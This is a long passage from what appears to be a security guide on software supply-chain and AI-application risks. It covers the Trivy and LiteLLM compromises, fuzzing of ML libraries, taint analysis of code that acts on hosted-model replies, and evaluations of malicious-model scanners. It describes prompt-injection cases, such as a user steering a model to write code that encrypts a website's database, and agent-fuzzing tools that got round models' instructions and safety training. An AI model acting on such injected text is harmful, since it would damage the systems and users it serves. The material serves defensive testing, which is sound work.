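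A sandbox test that only installs a package would miss some of these cases. The tester should install the package, start a new Python session, import the package and then use its main functions, with a trace running throughout. Reading cloud credentials or contacting an unknown server would be suspicious at any step. The sandbox should contain fake credentials, as in a model test.

The Trivy attack began in late February, when attackers exploited a configuration mistake to steal an access token. The maintainers replaced their credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March, the attackers published a malicious version of the program and altered 76 of the 77 version tags for its GitHub Action, a component that runs Trivy automatically in other people's projects. Projects that used one of the altered tags to select an existing version then received the attackers' code instead.

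The altered component stole credentials before running the normal scan. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, says users saw the expected output and might not have noticed anything wrong. It advises identifying GitHub Actions by their full commit hash, because an attacker can move a version tag to different code. GitHub even displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered tags.

LiteLLM's developers used Trivy to scan LiteLLM. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the attackers obtained LiteLLM's PyPI credentials through Trivy and published the two malicious versions five days later. Users downloaded them more than 119,000 times in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. A scanner doesn't need permission to publish software, so a team should run it in a separate job that has no access to release credentials.

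### The October attack on LiteLLM

After the March attack, LiteLLM built a new release pipeline, the automated system that builds and publishes its software. Its *Security Update* (2026) lists isolated environments and stronger security gates among the changes. Seven months later, the company's own pipeline published malware again.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when somebody at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. Staff noticed, removed the file and listed its keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key.

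On 10 October an attacker used that key to enter the platform, which held a GitHub access token so that its agents could propose code changes. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and nobody had limited its permissions, so it gave the attacker control of every repository. The attacker then collected more credentials from the repositories, including the tokens of two engineers.

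The attacker then tried to make the release system fetch the package from a malicious repository. The repository's approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to turn them off.

A release also normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule the same week to allow more frequent releases, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

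The pipeline published version 1.107.0 at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00, and PyPI's copies were frozen by 13:23. The company took almost another hour to remove the container images, because it had to wake the people with access to them.

Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads of the compromised LiteLLM release. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals use stolen cloud accounts to run AI services at the victim's expense. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found two components that ran every time Python started, so a program could trigger the malware without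 using LiteLLM.

A signature check would not have helped, because LiteLLM's own pipeline had built and signed the release. LiteLLM has since replaced its stored signing key with keyless signing, which leaves no long-lived key for an attacker to steal. That change alone would not stop an attacker who controls the pipeline.

### Waiting before installing a new release

PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations in March took whatever version was newest. The estimate comes from comparing 119,000 downloads in 152 minutes, or about 780 a minute, with the usual rate of roughly 1,700 a minute for all versions. Users with a lockfile would have kept their old version until they next updated the lockfile.

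To protect updates, PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore very recent releases. With a three-day cooldown, the shop would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks, because PyPI removed each release within three hours. A cooldown would not have protected projects that used Trivy's altered tags, because those tags were for versions that already existed.

The cooldown also delays security fixes unless the team makes an exception. Dependabot and Renovate, two services that propose dependency updates, skip it for security updates by default, but anyone installing a fix manually has to override it.

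A scanner can inspect different files from those installed if it and the installer unpack a package differently. PyPI found that uv, a popular installer, unpacked some ZIP archives differently from many other Python tools. PyPI knows of no attack that used this difference and now rejects such archives.

### Searching library code for unsafe loading calls

Developers can look for flaws like the one in Transformers4Rec before anyone publishes an advisory. They start with a list of functions that can execute code from a file, such as `pickle.load`, `torch.load`, `joblib.load` and Hydra's `instantiate`. A code scanner finds every call to these functions, and a reviewer checks each call's settings.

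The next task is taint analysis, which checks whether data from an untrusted source can reach the call. In Transformers4Rec, the route was short because the library passed the user's chosen checkpoint to `torch.load`. In larger libraries, the data may pass through several functions, and a wrapper with a harmless name may hide the dangerous call. The reviewer can confirm a finding in a sandbox with a file that only prints a message.

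This method works best for mistakes that have a recognisable form in the code. It is less useful for memory errors in compiled libraries, where a function may handle ordinary inputs correctly and fail only when an input has an unusual size or value.

### Fuzzing PyTorch and TensorFlow

Fuzzing searches for such errors by feeding a program many unusual or malformed inputs until it crashes or misbehaves. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which branches of the code each input reaches. It keeps the inputs that reach new branches and makes small changes to them, so that later inputs gradually reach deeper into the program.

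Random bytes rarely make a valid input for a machine-learning library, so each function needs a harness, a small program that converts the bytes into arguments and calls the function. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (Qin, Naziri and colleagues, 2025) presents FlashFuzz, a tool that uses a language model to write these harnesses. FlashFuzz gives the model the function's documentation and a template, then asks for corrections if a harness doesn't compile or doesn't test the intended function.

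Their example is PyTorch's `fmod`, which calculates remainders after division. The harness turns the bytes into a tensor as follows:

1. The first byte is 19. The harness supports 12 data types, and 19 divided by 12 leaves 7, the code for 32-bit decimal numbers.
2. The second byte is 10. Dividing by 4 leaves 2, so the tensor has two dimensions.
3. The next eight bytes give the lengths of the dimensions, 3 and 4.
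4. The remaining bytes supply the tensor's 12 values.

If the fuzzer changes the first byte to 20, the remainder becomes 8 and the harness creates 8-bit integers instead. Small changes like this let the fuzzer test many combinations of type, shape and value. In `fmod`, the fuzzer found a large negative number that crashed the program, and PyTorch's developers confirmed the bug.

FlashFuzz produced working harnesses for 1,151 PyTorch functions and 662 TensorFlow functions. It achieved 101% to 213% more code coverage than three earlier tools, ACETest, PathFinder and TitanFuzz. It also found 5 to 17 more distinct crashes in PyTorch than each of them, and 11 to 18 more in TensorFlow.

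They then ran longer tests on the latest versions, for eight hours per function, and checked whether each crash also occurred through the library's normal Python interface. They found 42 new bugs, 20 in PyTorch and 22 in TensorFlow, and the developers had fixed eight of them. If every function ran for the full eight hours, the tests took about 14,500 hours of computing, or 20 months on a machine that runs one test at a time, so few users of these libraries could repeat them for every release.

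A crash is not always a security flaw. An attacker can exploit the `fmod` bug only if a program lets outsiders choose the number, in which case they could repeatedly stop the service. FlashFuzz tests calculations, not model loaders. Testing a loader would require a harness that passes it altered model files.

Some serious errors don't cause a crash. *GPU-Fuzz (2026)* reports 13 new bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle, another machine-learning framework, most of them silent memory errors. A fuzzer needs a memory checker to detect these, because the program may keep running with corrupted data.

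### AI systems that find flaws

Other researchers use language models to guide the fuzzing itself. *May the Feedback Be with You! (2025)* describes FUEL, which compares how different parts of a framework carry out the same calculation. The researchers reported 98 bugs in PyTorch and six in TensorFlow. PyTorch's developers confirmed 87 and fixed 53, while TensorFlow's developers confirmed all six but had fixed none. One of the TensorFlow bugs, CVE-2025-55559, lets an attacker stop a program by choosing a particular setting for an image-processing layer.

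By 2026, AI agents could do much more of the work alone. Lbath and colleagues reviewed the evidence for software in general, counting an ability only if most of the system's results were valid. They found that by October 2025, agents could discover, confirm and patch real vulnerabilities without human help. Models with public weights matched them at discovery and confirmation within months. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, almost always without human help.

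Lbath and colleagues examined more than 300,000 CVE records and the timelines of about 1,400 coordinated disclosures, in which a finder gives the developers time to prepare a fix before publishing the details. The number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, and a larger share were of high or critical severity. Severe bugs that had survived for a decade or more appeared several times as often as before. Neither the time from report to fix nor the time from disclosure to attack changed noticeably.

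These figures cover all software, so they may not match the pattern in machine-learning libraries. If they do, more flaws will be open as reports increase, even if repair times stay the same. A project that receives 10 valid reports a week and takes eight weeks to fix each one has about 80 open. With 20 reports a week and the same repair time, it has about 160 open, even though its developers fix twice as many flaws each week.

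The customary 90-day period for coordinated disclosure also depends on others being unlikely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. That rate could rise if many people use similar models to search the same popular libraries, which would make a long wait for a patch riskier.

Users also add delay. Another study that Lbath and colleagues cite found that large organisations may need over half a year to install a client-software patch on 90% of their computers. The shop can scan its lockfile every day, because a new advisory may apply to a version it installed months ago.

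## Scanning applications that call third-party AI services

A dependency scan covers the libraries in the shop's web application, including the client library that contacts the hosted language model, but not the code that the shop's developers wrote. That code sends a summary of each complaint to another company's model and acts on the reply, so it can leak data or run a stranger's commands even if every library is up to date.

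A key written into the code lets anyone who reads the code use the service at the shop's expense. The summary may include a customer's name or address, which the provider doesn't need. An outsider who can change where the application sends its requests can receive the key and the summaries and write the replies.

An AI service's reply can do harm if the application passes it unchecked to a shell, a database, a browser or a code interpreter. The model responds to text from the application's users, so a user can try to control the reply through prompt injection. Developers may still trust the reply because it comes from a company they pay. *Generative AI Models* (2024) gives the example of a website that answers mathematical questions by running code that a language model writes. An attacker could phrase a question so that the model writes code to encrypt the website's database, and the website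 would run it.

### Finding the calls and the keys

The static scan starts by listing every place where the application contacts a model. Searching for the provider's address and the client library's name finds the direct calls. But developers often wrap these calls in their own functions, and the search misses code that uses only the wrapper function's name.

*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that recognises 97 common ways of calling a model, 49 from providers and 48 from libraries such as LiteLLM. The scanner then uses a language model to find developers' own wrappers. In a test on 4,772 public code repositories, adding the wrappers raised the number of correct alarms from 79 to 95.

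For each call, the team should record in the service's inventory entry where the address is set. Many client libraries let an environment variable override the address, so the team has to check the server's settings as well as the code.

Scanners search for keys the same way they search for secrets in saved notebook outputs, by matching known formats and measuring randomness. They should search the project's whole history, including deleted lines, as well as container images and the JavaScript that the application sends to browsers. If a scanner finds a real key, the shop should cancel it, as with the token in its notebook.

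*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) by GitGuardian, which sells a secret scanner, counts 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, including 113,000 DeepSeek keys. The total rose 81% from 2024, while public commits on GitHub grew by 43%, so the growth in code explains only part of the increase. The count does not show how many of the keys still worked. GitGuardian also reports that GitHub's push protection, which tries to block uploads containing keys, is much more likely to miss keys from newer vendors. A team that uses a new provider should test its scanner with a cancelled key from that provider.

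Key scanners also raise false alarms. Developers commonly use the dotenv pattern, which keeps keys in a settings file outside the shared code and loads them when the application starts. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) found that language models acting as code scanners very often flagged this pattern as a hard-coded secret. The alarm would be justified only if somebody had uploaded the settings file with the code.

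### Ten lines from the shop's application

Suppose the shop asks the hosted model for a draft reply to the customer and a proposed outcome, which should be "refund", "replace" or "refuse". `RULES` contains the shop's instructions to the model.

```python
 1  KEY = "the-real-key-is-here"
 2  URL = os.environ["REPLY_URL"]
 3  def draft(return_id, summary):
 4      ask = {"model": "latest", "prompt": RULES + summary}
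 5      r = requests.post(URL, json=ask, headers={"Authorization": KEY})
 6      answer = r.json()
 7      outcome = answer["outcome"]
 8      sql = f"UPDATE returns SET outcome = '{outcome}' WHERE id = {return_id}"
 9      db.execute(sql)
10      return "<p>" + answer["text"] + "</p>"
```

Taint analysis needs a list of sources, where untrusted data enters, and a list of sinks, the functions that could do harm with it. Here the source is the service's reply, which arrives in `r` on line 5. The analysis marks `r` as tainted, along with everything the program makes from it: `answer` on line 6, `outcome` on line 7 and `sql` on line 8. Line 9 passes the tainted text to a sink, the function that runs database commands. Line 10 also puts text from `answer` into a web page.

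Line 8 puts the outcome between quotation marks inside a database command. If the reply contains a quotation mark, the database may treat the words after it as part of the command. This mistake, called SQL injection, is much older than language models. *Prompt to SQL Injections in LLM Integrated Web Applications Risks and Defenses* reports versions of it that work through a model's reply in five real applications. Line 10 has a similar flaw, because a browser would run any script in the reply.

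The repair replaces the last four lines:

```python
        outcome = answer["outcome"]
        if outcome not in ("refund", "replace", "refuse"):
            raise ValueError("unexpected outcome")
        sql = "UPDATE returns SET outcome = ? WHERE id = ?"
        db.execute(sql, (outcome, return_id))
        return "<p>" + html.escape(answer["text"]) + "</p>"
```

The question marks tell the database where to put the two values, which it then never reads as commands. `html.escape` makes the browser display the reply as text. The earlier lines need changes too:

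| Line | Problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The key is in the code | Load it from a secret store and cancel the old one |
| 2 | Whoever controls the setting decides who receives the data | Accept only the provider's own address, over an encrypted connection |
| 4 | The summary may contain personal details, and "latest" may refer to a different model next month | Remove details the model doesn't need, and request a dated version |
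| 5 | The application sets no limit on waiting time or reply size | Set both limits |

A scanner with a crude rule might still flag the repaired code. *Self-Evolving Static Analysis via LLM Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) compares two nearly identical programs. One joins a user's input to a database command, and the other passes the input separately, as the repaired code does. A rule that flags any `execute()` call with tainted data nearby flags both. A better rule checks only the argument that contains the command for tainted data.

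After the repair, a customer can still write a message that makes the model return "refund", which is on the list of permitted values. Taint analysis can't detect this, because nothing dangerous reaches the database. The shop should have an employee approve each refund.

Replies that contain code or file names are harder to check. He et al. describe a component for ComfyUI, a visual workflow tool, that ran Python code from a model after checking it against a denylist. The list left out a function that could write files. The researchers recommend an allowlist or a sandbox instead. gpt-engineer, which lets a model edit a project's files, checked that each path began with the project's folder, but it did this before resolving the path, so a file could end up outside that folder. As with ONNX weights, the program has to resolve the path before checking it.

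### How many alarms are real

A team may need to write its own rule for model replies. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the widely used code scanners CodeQL and Semgrep do not treat a model's reply as a source, so they lose track of any data that passes through the model. GitHub, which develops CodeQL, has added rules that treat the prompt as a sink. GitHub's *CodeQL documentation* lists an experimental one for Python, and *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection* (GitHub, 2026) describes one for JavaScript that looks for users' text in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. These rules help find places where outsiders can influence a model. But the shop's application is meant to put customers' text in a prompt, so an alarm on line 4 would be of little use in checking lines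 9 and 10.

*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) was the first large study of dangerous replies. (RCE stands for remote code execution.) The researchers' tool, LLMSmith, looks for chains of function calls that lead from a function application developers use to one that executes code. It found 51 chains in 11 frameworks for building applications on language models, such as LangChain. The researchers could run code of their choice through 44 of the chains, and the other seven (13.7%) were false alarms. They reported 20 vulnerabilities in the frameworks, and the frameworks' developers confirmed 17. They also attacked 51 applications and succeeded with 17 (14 of the 24 whose source code they had, and three of the other 27).

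LLMSmith did far worse on complete applications. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 20 popular agents, applications in which a language model chooses which functions to run. It found 10 real flaws, missed 25 and raised 332 false alarms, so 97% of its alarms were wrong. Some false alarms arose because LLMSmith matched functions by name, which linked unrelated parts of the code. In other cases, users could not influence the data that reached the dangerous function, or the developers had added a check that LLMSmith did not recognise. Sixteen of the missed flaws involved dangerous functions that were not on its list of three.

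TaintP2X has 236 dangerous functions on its list and traces data as well as calls. A language model then reviews the alarms and discards those where the code checks the reply properly or where users can't influence the prompt. The results from the 4,772 repositories show what each step adds:

| Steps in use | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taint analysis from known interfaces | 79 | 139 | 36% |
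| The same, with developers' wrappers | 95 | 168 | 36% |
| Adding a language model's review of each path | 85 | 47 | 64% |
| Adding a check that users can influence the prompt | 78 | 36 | 68% |

The filters removed most of the false alarms, but also 17 of the 95 correct ones. He et al. count only four missed flaws in the final version, which doesn't fit their other figures. Without the filters, TaintP2X raised 263 alarms, about one for every 18 repositories, so a team with one application could leave the filters off and read every alarm. The researchers reported 40 cases to developers, who had confirmed seven when the paper was written.

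Some false alarms occur because a reply may not depend on everything in the prompt. Xu, Cheng and colleagues tested 353 pairs of a prompt input and a dangerous function. Treating every reply as tainted caught all 110 real paths, but only 31.2% of the alarms were correct. Their method, PRISM, checks separately whether the input affects the reply and whether the reply reaches the dangerous function. It caught 93.6% of the real paths, and 72.5% of its alarms were correct. The second check probably accounts for most of the improvement, since only 7% of inputs in their wider sample had no effect on the reply.

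*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) links inputs to replies by measuring a model's attention to each part of a recorded prompt as it writes the reply. The method removed between 43.9% and 65.6% of false links, depending on the model, and missed about 1% of true ones. Customers of a hosted service can't measure attention inside the provider's model, but measuring it in an open model given the same prompt and reply was about as accurate. The 1% is an average over calls similar to those used for calibration, so it may not hold for prompts an attacker has made deliberately unusual.

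### Replacing the service with a test double

Static scanners also miss ordinary flaws in web applications. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that Semgrep flagged 32.4% of the exploitable applications written by one language model. Flagged applications were no more likely to be exploitable than working applications overall (38.6% compared with 41.0%). *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) studies Python code that passes both Bandit and Semgrep but is exploitable when run.

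For the dynamic scan, the shop replaces the hosted model with a test double, a small program that returns replies in place of the service. The tester can then choose every reply, without having to prompt a real model into producing a hostile one.

1. Run a copy of the application in a sandbox, with an invented key, invented customers and a test database.
2. Direct its requests to the test double, block all other outgoing connections and log every attempt to make one.
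3. Send a complaint through the application for each prepared reply.
4. Record the database commands, the finished web page, the system calls and the memory use.
5. Search the outgoing traffic for the invented key and customer details.

These replies would expose the weaknesses in the original ten lines:

| Reply | What the original code does | What the repaired code should do |
|---|---|---|
| JSON that stops halfway | Fails on line 6 | Log the error and pass the complaint to an employee |
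| An outcome that contains an apostrophe | Sends the database a broken command | Reject the outcome and leave the database unchanged |
| Text with a harmless HTML tag for bold type | Shows bold text on the page | Shows the tag itself |
| Several gigabytes of text | Loads all of it into memory | Stop reading at the size limit |
| Nothing at all | Waits indefinitely on line 5 | Give up after a set time |

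The apostrophe and the bold tag do no damage, but they show that the database or browser is interpreting the reply as instructions. For an application that runs commands, the tester can monitor the dangerous functions and check whether a harmless marker from the reply reaches them.

The test double receives each request, so the tester can read everything the provider would have received. It is easy to overlook requests to other companies, such as an error-monitoring service that may receive the whole prompt whenever the application fails. Most traffic is encrypted, so a network log may show only its destination and size. The tester can read the contents by routing the traffic through a proxy that the test copy of the application trusts.

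Agents need an extra test for runaway resource use, because a reply can make them start another task or call the model again. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* describes AgentDoS, a tool that writes prompts to make agents use excessive resources. It found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of 20 agents. The tester can simulate this problem with a test double that always returns replies that trigger another step, and check that the application stops.

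### Testing with the real model

A test double shows how the application would handle a hostile reply, but not whether a user could get the real model to write one. AgentFuzz, a tool from Liu, Zhang and colleagues, tests the whole route from the user's prompt to the dangerous function.

AgentFuzz uses static analysis to find dangerous functions and the chains of calls that lead to them. The names of the functions in a chain usually describe what they do, so a language model can use the names to write a prompt that should make the agent call those functions. AgentFuzz runs the prompt, measures how close the agent came to the dangerous function and rewrites the prompt to get closer. It reports a flaw only when a harmless marker from the prompt reaches the dangerous function.

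In the 20 agents, AgentFuzz examined 828 places where the code called a dangerous function and found 34 flaws with no false alarms. The tests took 69 hours of processor time in total. All 34 flaws were exploitable, although for 14 the researchers had to get round the model's instructions or its safety training. Some developers had relied on those defences. In TaskWeaver, for example, Microsoft instructed the model to reject risky requests, but a check in the code would have been more dependable.

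The researchers report that AgentFuzz caught 97% of the flaws they already knew about. They also inspected 83 of the 794 calls it had passed and found one real flaw, in which the agent stored the attacker's text and used it in a later exchange. At that rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws among the 794 calls, though one example is a weak basis for an estimate.

He and colleagues later compared the tools on 35 known flaws. TaintP2X found 27, LLMSmith 17 and AgentFuzz seven, but AgentFuzz could analyse only 12 of the cases. Of those 12, TaintP2X found 10, and AgentFuzz found the two that TaintP2X missed. A team with enough time should therefore use static and dynamic tests together.

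Some flaws appear only when an agent uses several functions in sequence, for example by downloading a file, saving it and running it. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, looked for such sequences in another set of 20 agents. They confirmed 365 flaws, of which 302 needed more than one function. Their initial prompts made the agents follow the intended sequence in 27% of cases, which rose to 95% after the tool revised the prompts using records of what the agents did. A test can therefore pass simply because the agent never reached the flawed code.

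A language model may also answer the same prompt differently each time. If a prompt produces a harmful reply with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* tests all pass is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose the model writes a harmful reply to a prompt 2% of the time. A single test would pass 98% of the time, and 50 tests would all pass 36% of the time. The team would need 149 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. An application that handles 1,000 such prompts a day would receive about 20 harmful replies.

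Liu, Zhang and colleagues reduced the variation by setting the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero. This makes a test easier to repeat, but the result may not apply to an application that uses a different temperature. Repeating a prompt also doesn't test other prompts, and an attacker can try as many as the service allows. The test double avoids this problem because the same reply should produce the same result every time. If the application handles every kind of hostile reply safely, its security depends much less on how often the model writes one.

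### What the shop cannot scan

An organization that calls a third-party AI service can scan only its own side of the connection. It can't inspect the provider's model or servers, or vet the staff who have access to the prompts. A clean scan of the application gives no information about any of these, and the provider can change them without notice.

Changing the model can also change the result of a dynamic test. Xu, Cheng and colleagues tried to reproduce past prompt injection flaws in OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only six still worked, and the researchers attribute the other failures to the models' safety training. The same code could become exploitable again if its owner switched to a model with weaker safety training.

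A contract with the provider can cover some of the risks that a scan can't. It can limit how long the provider keeps prompts, forbid the provider to train models on them, name the other companies that may handle them, and require the provider to report breaches quickly. It can also require notice before the provider changes or withdraws a model. The customer usually can't check whether the provider keeps these promises, but it can hold the provider responsible for breaking them.

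Pinning a version means requesting a dated release of the model instead of "latest", so that planned upgrades don't change the replies unexpectedly. It is weaker than checking the hash of a downloaded file, because the shop has to trust that the provider is running the version it names. The provider may also change the filters or other software around the model. Providers eventually withdraw old versions, so the shop should repeat its tests with the replacement before switching.

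Many providers publish a system card for each model, which describes the safety tests they ran and the weaknesses they found. Some also give customers an outside auditor's report on their security controls. The shop should check which model, services and dates these documents cover. The documents can help the shop choose a provider, but they don't cover its prompts or the code that handles the replies.

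The shop can watch for changes itself by sending the same invented complaints to the service every day and comparing the outcomes. If the service returns the model's name with each reply, the application should log it. A sudden shift in the outcomes or a new name in the log would be a reason to repeat the tests with the real model.

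## Testing a scanner before relying on it

The shop can test the scanners it runs on its own files, though it can't scan its provider's model. Published scores are only a starting point, because they depend on which files the researchers chose and how they counted unclear results. The same scanner can do well in one study and badly in another.

### Coverage, error rates and precision

Qin and colleagues ran four scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle-based models. One of the four was ModelScan, and its published percentages correspond to these counts:

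| | Flagged | Passed | Not read | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Malicious** | 76 | 7 | 9 | 92 |
| **Harmless** | 37 | 713 | 209 | 959 |

Four measures summarise the table:

| Measure | Meaning | ModelScan's result |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning coverage | Share of all files for which the scanner gives a verdict | 833 of 1,051, or 79.3% |
| False-positive rate | Share of the harmless files it read that it flagged | 37 of 750, or 4.9% |
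| False-negative rate | Share of the malicious files it read that it passed | 7 of 83, or 8.4% |
| Precision | Share of its alerts that concern malicious files | 76 of 113, or 67% |

Both error rates leave out the 218 files that ModelScan could not read. Excluding them is legitimate as long as the results also give the share of files the scanner could read, because a scanner that flagged one malicious file and failed to read the other 91 would have a false-negative rate of 0%.

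A team has to decide whether to allow or block files that the scanner leaves unread. If it allows them, nine more malicious models get in, and the share that ModelScan fails to stop rises to 17.4% (16 of 92). If it blocks them, only seven malicious models get in, but it also blocks 209 harmless ones. With the 37 false alarms, someone would have to review or give up 246 of the 959 harmless models (25.7%). A team should work out both results before choosing a scanner, because the published error rates don't reflect either policy.

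### Four scanners on the same files

The other scanners in the comparison were PickleScan, Fickling and DITTO, which reconstructs what a pickle would do and has a language model judge it. The last two columns are calculated from the published results:

| Scanner | Coverage | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Caught, of all 92 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 76 | 67% |
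| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 85 | 24% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 82 | 8% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 92 | 93% |

PickleScan caught every malicious file it could read, but it could not read seven that Qin and colleagues had stored in archives and compressed formats. The researchers made those seven files, and two others that used pickle's extension registry, to show weaknesses in the older scanners, so the test favours DITTO. The other 83 malicious files came from an earlier collection. PickleScan caught all of them, Fickling caught 82 and ModelScan caught 76.

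DITTO's advantage is therefore that it raises fewer false alarms. It raised seven on average, compared with 37 for ModelScan, about 270 for PickleScan and 951 for Fickling. It took 4.2 seconds per file, while the others took between 0.16 and 0.25, but a reviewer would need far longer than four seconds to deal with one false alarm.

Fickling's 99.5% was measured with its default allowlist, which few teams would keep unchanged. Users can add an import to the list once they know a file is safe, and Trail of Bits plans to keep expanding the list. A team that uses Fickling should test it with the list the team intends to use.

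The labels in a test can be wrong too. Qin and colleagues reclassified one supposedly malicious model as harmless after reading its instructions and running it in a sandbox. With only 92 malicious files, one wrong label can change the false-negative rate by about a percentage point.

### Why PickleScan's results reversed in another test

Nambiar and colleagues compared PickleScan with DynaHug, their scanner that learns how harmless models behave while loading. PickleScan flagged none of 2,025 harmless models but missed 958 of 2,025 malicious ones (47%). In the DITTO comparison, by contrast, it raised many false alarms and missed nothing it could read.

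The choice of harmless files is part of the explanation. Nambiar and colleagues used well-liked text-generation models and skipped any file that Hugging Face had marked as unsafe. Hugging Face's labels come partly from its own version of PickleScan, so this step removed the files most likely to trigger a false alarm. They left Hugging Face's scanners out of their comparison because of this bias but kept PickleScan, which they describe as the base version of one of those scanners.

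Qin and colleagues did almost the reverse. Of their 959 harmless models, 685 had no valid scan result from Hugging Face, 21 were files Hugging Face had marked as unsafe, and the other 253 came from Kellas and colleagues' collection.

The malicious files differed as well. Nambiar and colleagues made one batch of 1,000 by inserting 64 pieces of code from known malicious models. For a second batch of 1,000, they used 20 pieces of code that work through little-known PyPI libraries. PickleScan caught every file in the first batch but only 44 in the second, so the second batch accounts for 956 of its 958 misses. Since each of the 20 pieces would appear in about 50 files, PickleScan may have recognised just one of them. The 47% miss rate therefore mostly measures one kind of gap in a denylist, counted hundreds of times.

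The treatment of unclear verdicts probably widened the difference. PickleScan calls an unfamiliar import "suspicious" without counting it as an issue. Neither study explains how it converted this verdict into "harmless" or "malicious", but the results suggest that they made opposite choices:

- Nambiar and colleagues give an example of an attack that uses a PyPI library. They list PickleScan as missing it, although Hugging Face's version marked the same file as needing attention.
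- Qin and colleagues credit PickleScan with detecting both extension-registry attacks, although it had only reported an import that it did not know.

An earlier result supports this explanation. Ohayon and colleagues found that PickleScan flagged about 7% of the harmless models in the Kellas collection, while the figures from the DITTO comparison imply that it flagged nearly 40% of almost the same models. The researchers may have used different versions of PickleScan, but counting "suspicious" as an alarm would also produce an increase like this.

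Neither way of counting is clearly right. Hugging Face's version also marked a harmless model as needing attention because it imported PyTorch's `Tensor` class, a common import for a model. Treating "suspicious" as an alarm would probably have caught most of the 956 missed files but also raised many alerts like that one. A team should decide whether "suspicious" counts as an alarm before measuring the scanner, and then apply that rule throughout the test.

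### False alarms on a large hub

In these tests, between 9% and 50% of the files were malicious. On a real hub, the share is far smaller, which greatly reduces a scanner's precision even if its error rates stay the same. If *p* is the share of files that are malicious, *c* the share of those that the scanner catches and *f* its false-positive rate, then

precision = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a hub has a million files, of which 120 are malicious, and a scanner catches all 120 but has DITTO's false-positive rate of 0.7%. The scanner would also flag about 7,000 of the 999,880 harmless files, so only 120 of its roughly 7,120 alerts would be real. That is a precision of 1.7%, compared with DITTO's 93% in the test.

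The assumed rate of 120 per million agrees with the largest published measurement. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) ran their scanner, MalHug, for three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a financial technology company. They found 91 malicious models among the 705,991 repositories they could analyse, or 129 per million. Counting all 760,999 repositories listed at the time gives 120 per million.

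DITTO reads only pickle-based models, which are malicious more often than average. Of the 91 malicious models, 76 were pickle-based. The hub had about 363,000 pickle-based models, so about 210 per million were malicious. At that rate, 2.9% of the alerts would be real.

The true rate could be higher, because MalHug may have missed some malicious models, or lower, because some of the 91 were researchers' harmless demonstrations. Düzgün's search of Hugging Face in November 2026 found five malicious models in 3.27 million repositories. If that were the true rate, fewer than one alert in 4,000 would be real.

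Zhao and colleagues' first filter found the function `getattr` 3,775 times in pickle files, but they saw no malicious use when they inspected its arguments. A scanner that raised an alarm each time would have produced about 50 false alarms for every malicious pickle they found.

A perfect test score does not by itself show that a scanner is precise enough for a hub. If a test of *n* files produces no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. With the language model Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, DITTO raised no false alarms on 959 harmless files, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.3%, or about 3,100 false alarms per million files. For half of the alerts to be real, the rate would have to be about 0.012%, and testers would need to scan 25,000 harmless files without a false alarm to establish that.

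An alert is still informative. In the example, it raises the probability that a file is malicious from 0.012% to 1.7%, about 140 times higher. A small team also has few files to check. If the shop scanned 20 new models a year, a false-positive rate of 0.7% would cause one false alarm every seven years on average. PickleScan's rate of 28.7% would cause almost six a year.

### What Hugging Face's labels showed

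People who download a model see a scanner's label on the model's page but rarely see the scanner's error rates. Digregorio and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano tested these labels using the six flaws they had found in Keras and skops.

With Hugging Face's permission, the researchers uploaded a file that exploited each flaw. The flaws had already been public for several weeks. For comparison, they also uploaded Keras models with a harmless Lambda layer, a malicious Lambda layer or no Lambda layer. Every malicious file opened a command shell, and the researchers did not disguise the code.

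Hugging Face runs several scanners and displays the most severe result as the final label:

| File | Protect AI | JFrog | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras file that calls a system function (CVE-2025-1550) | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
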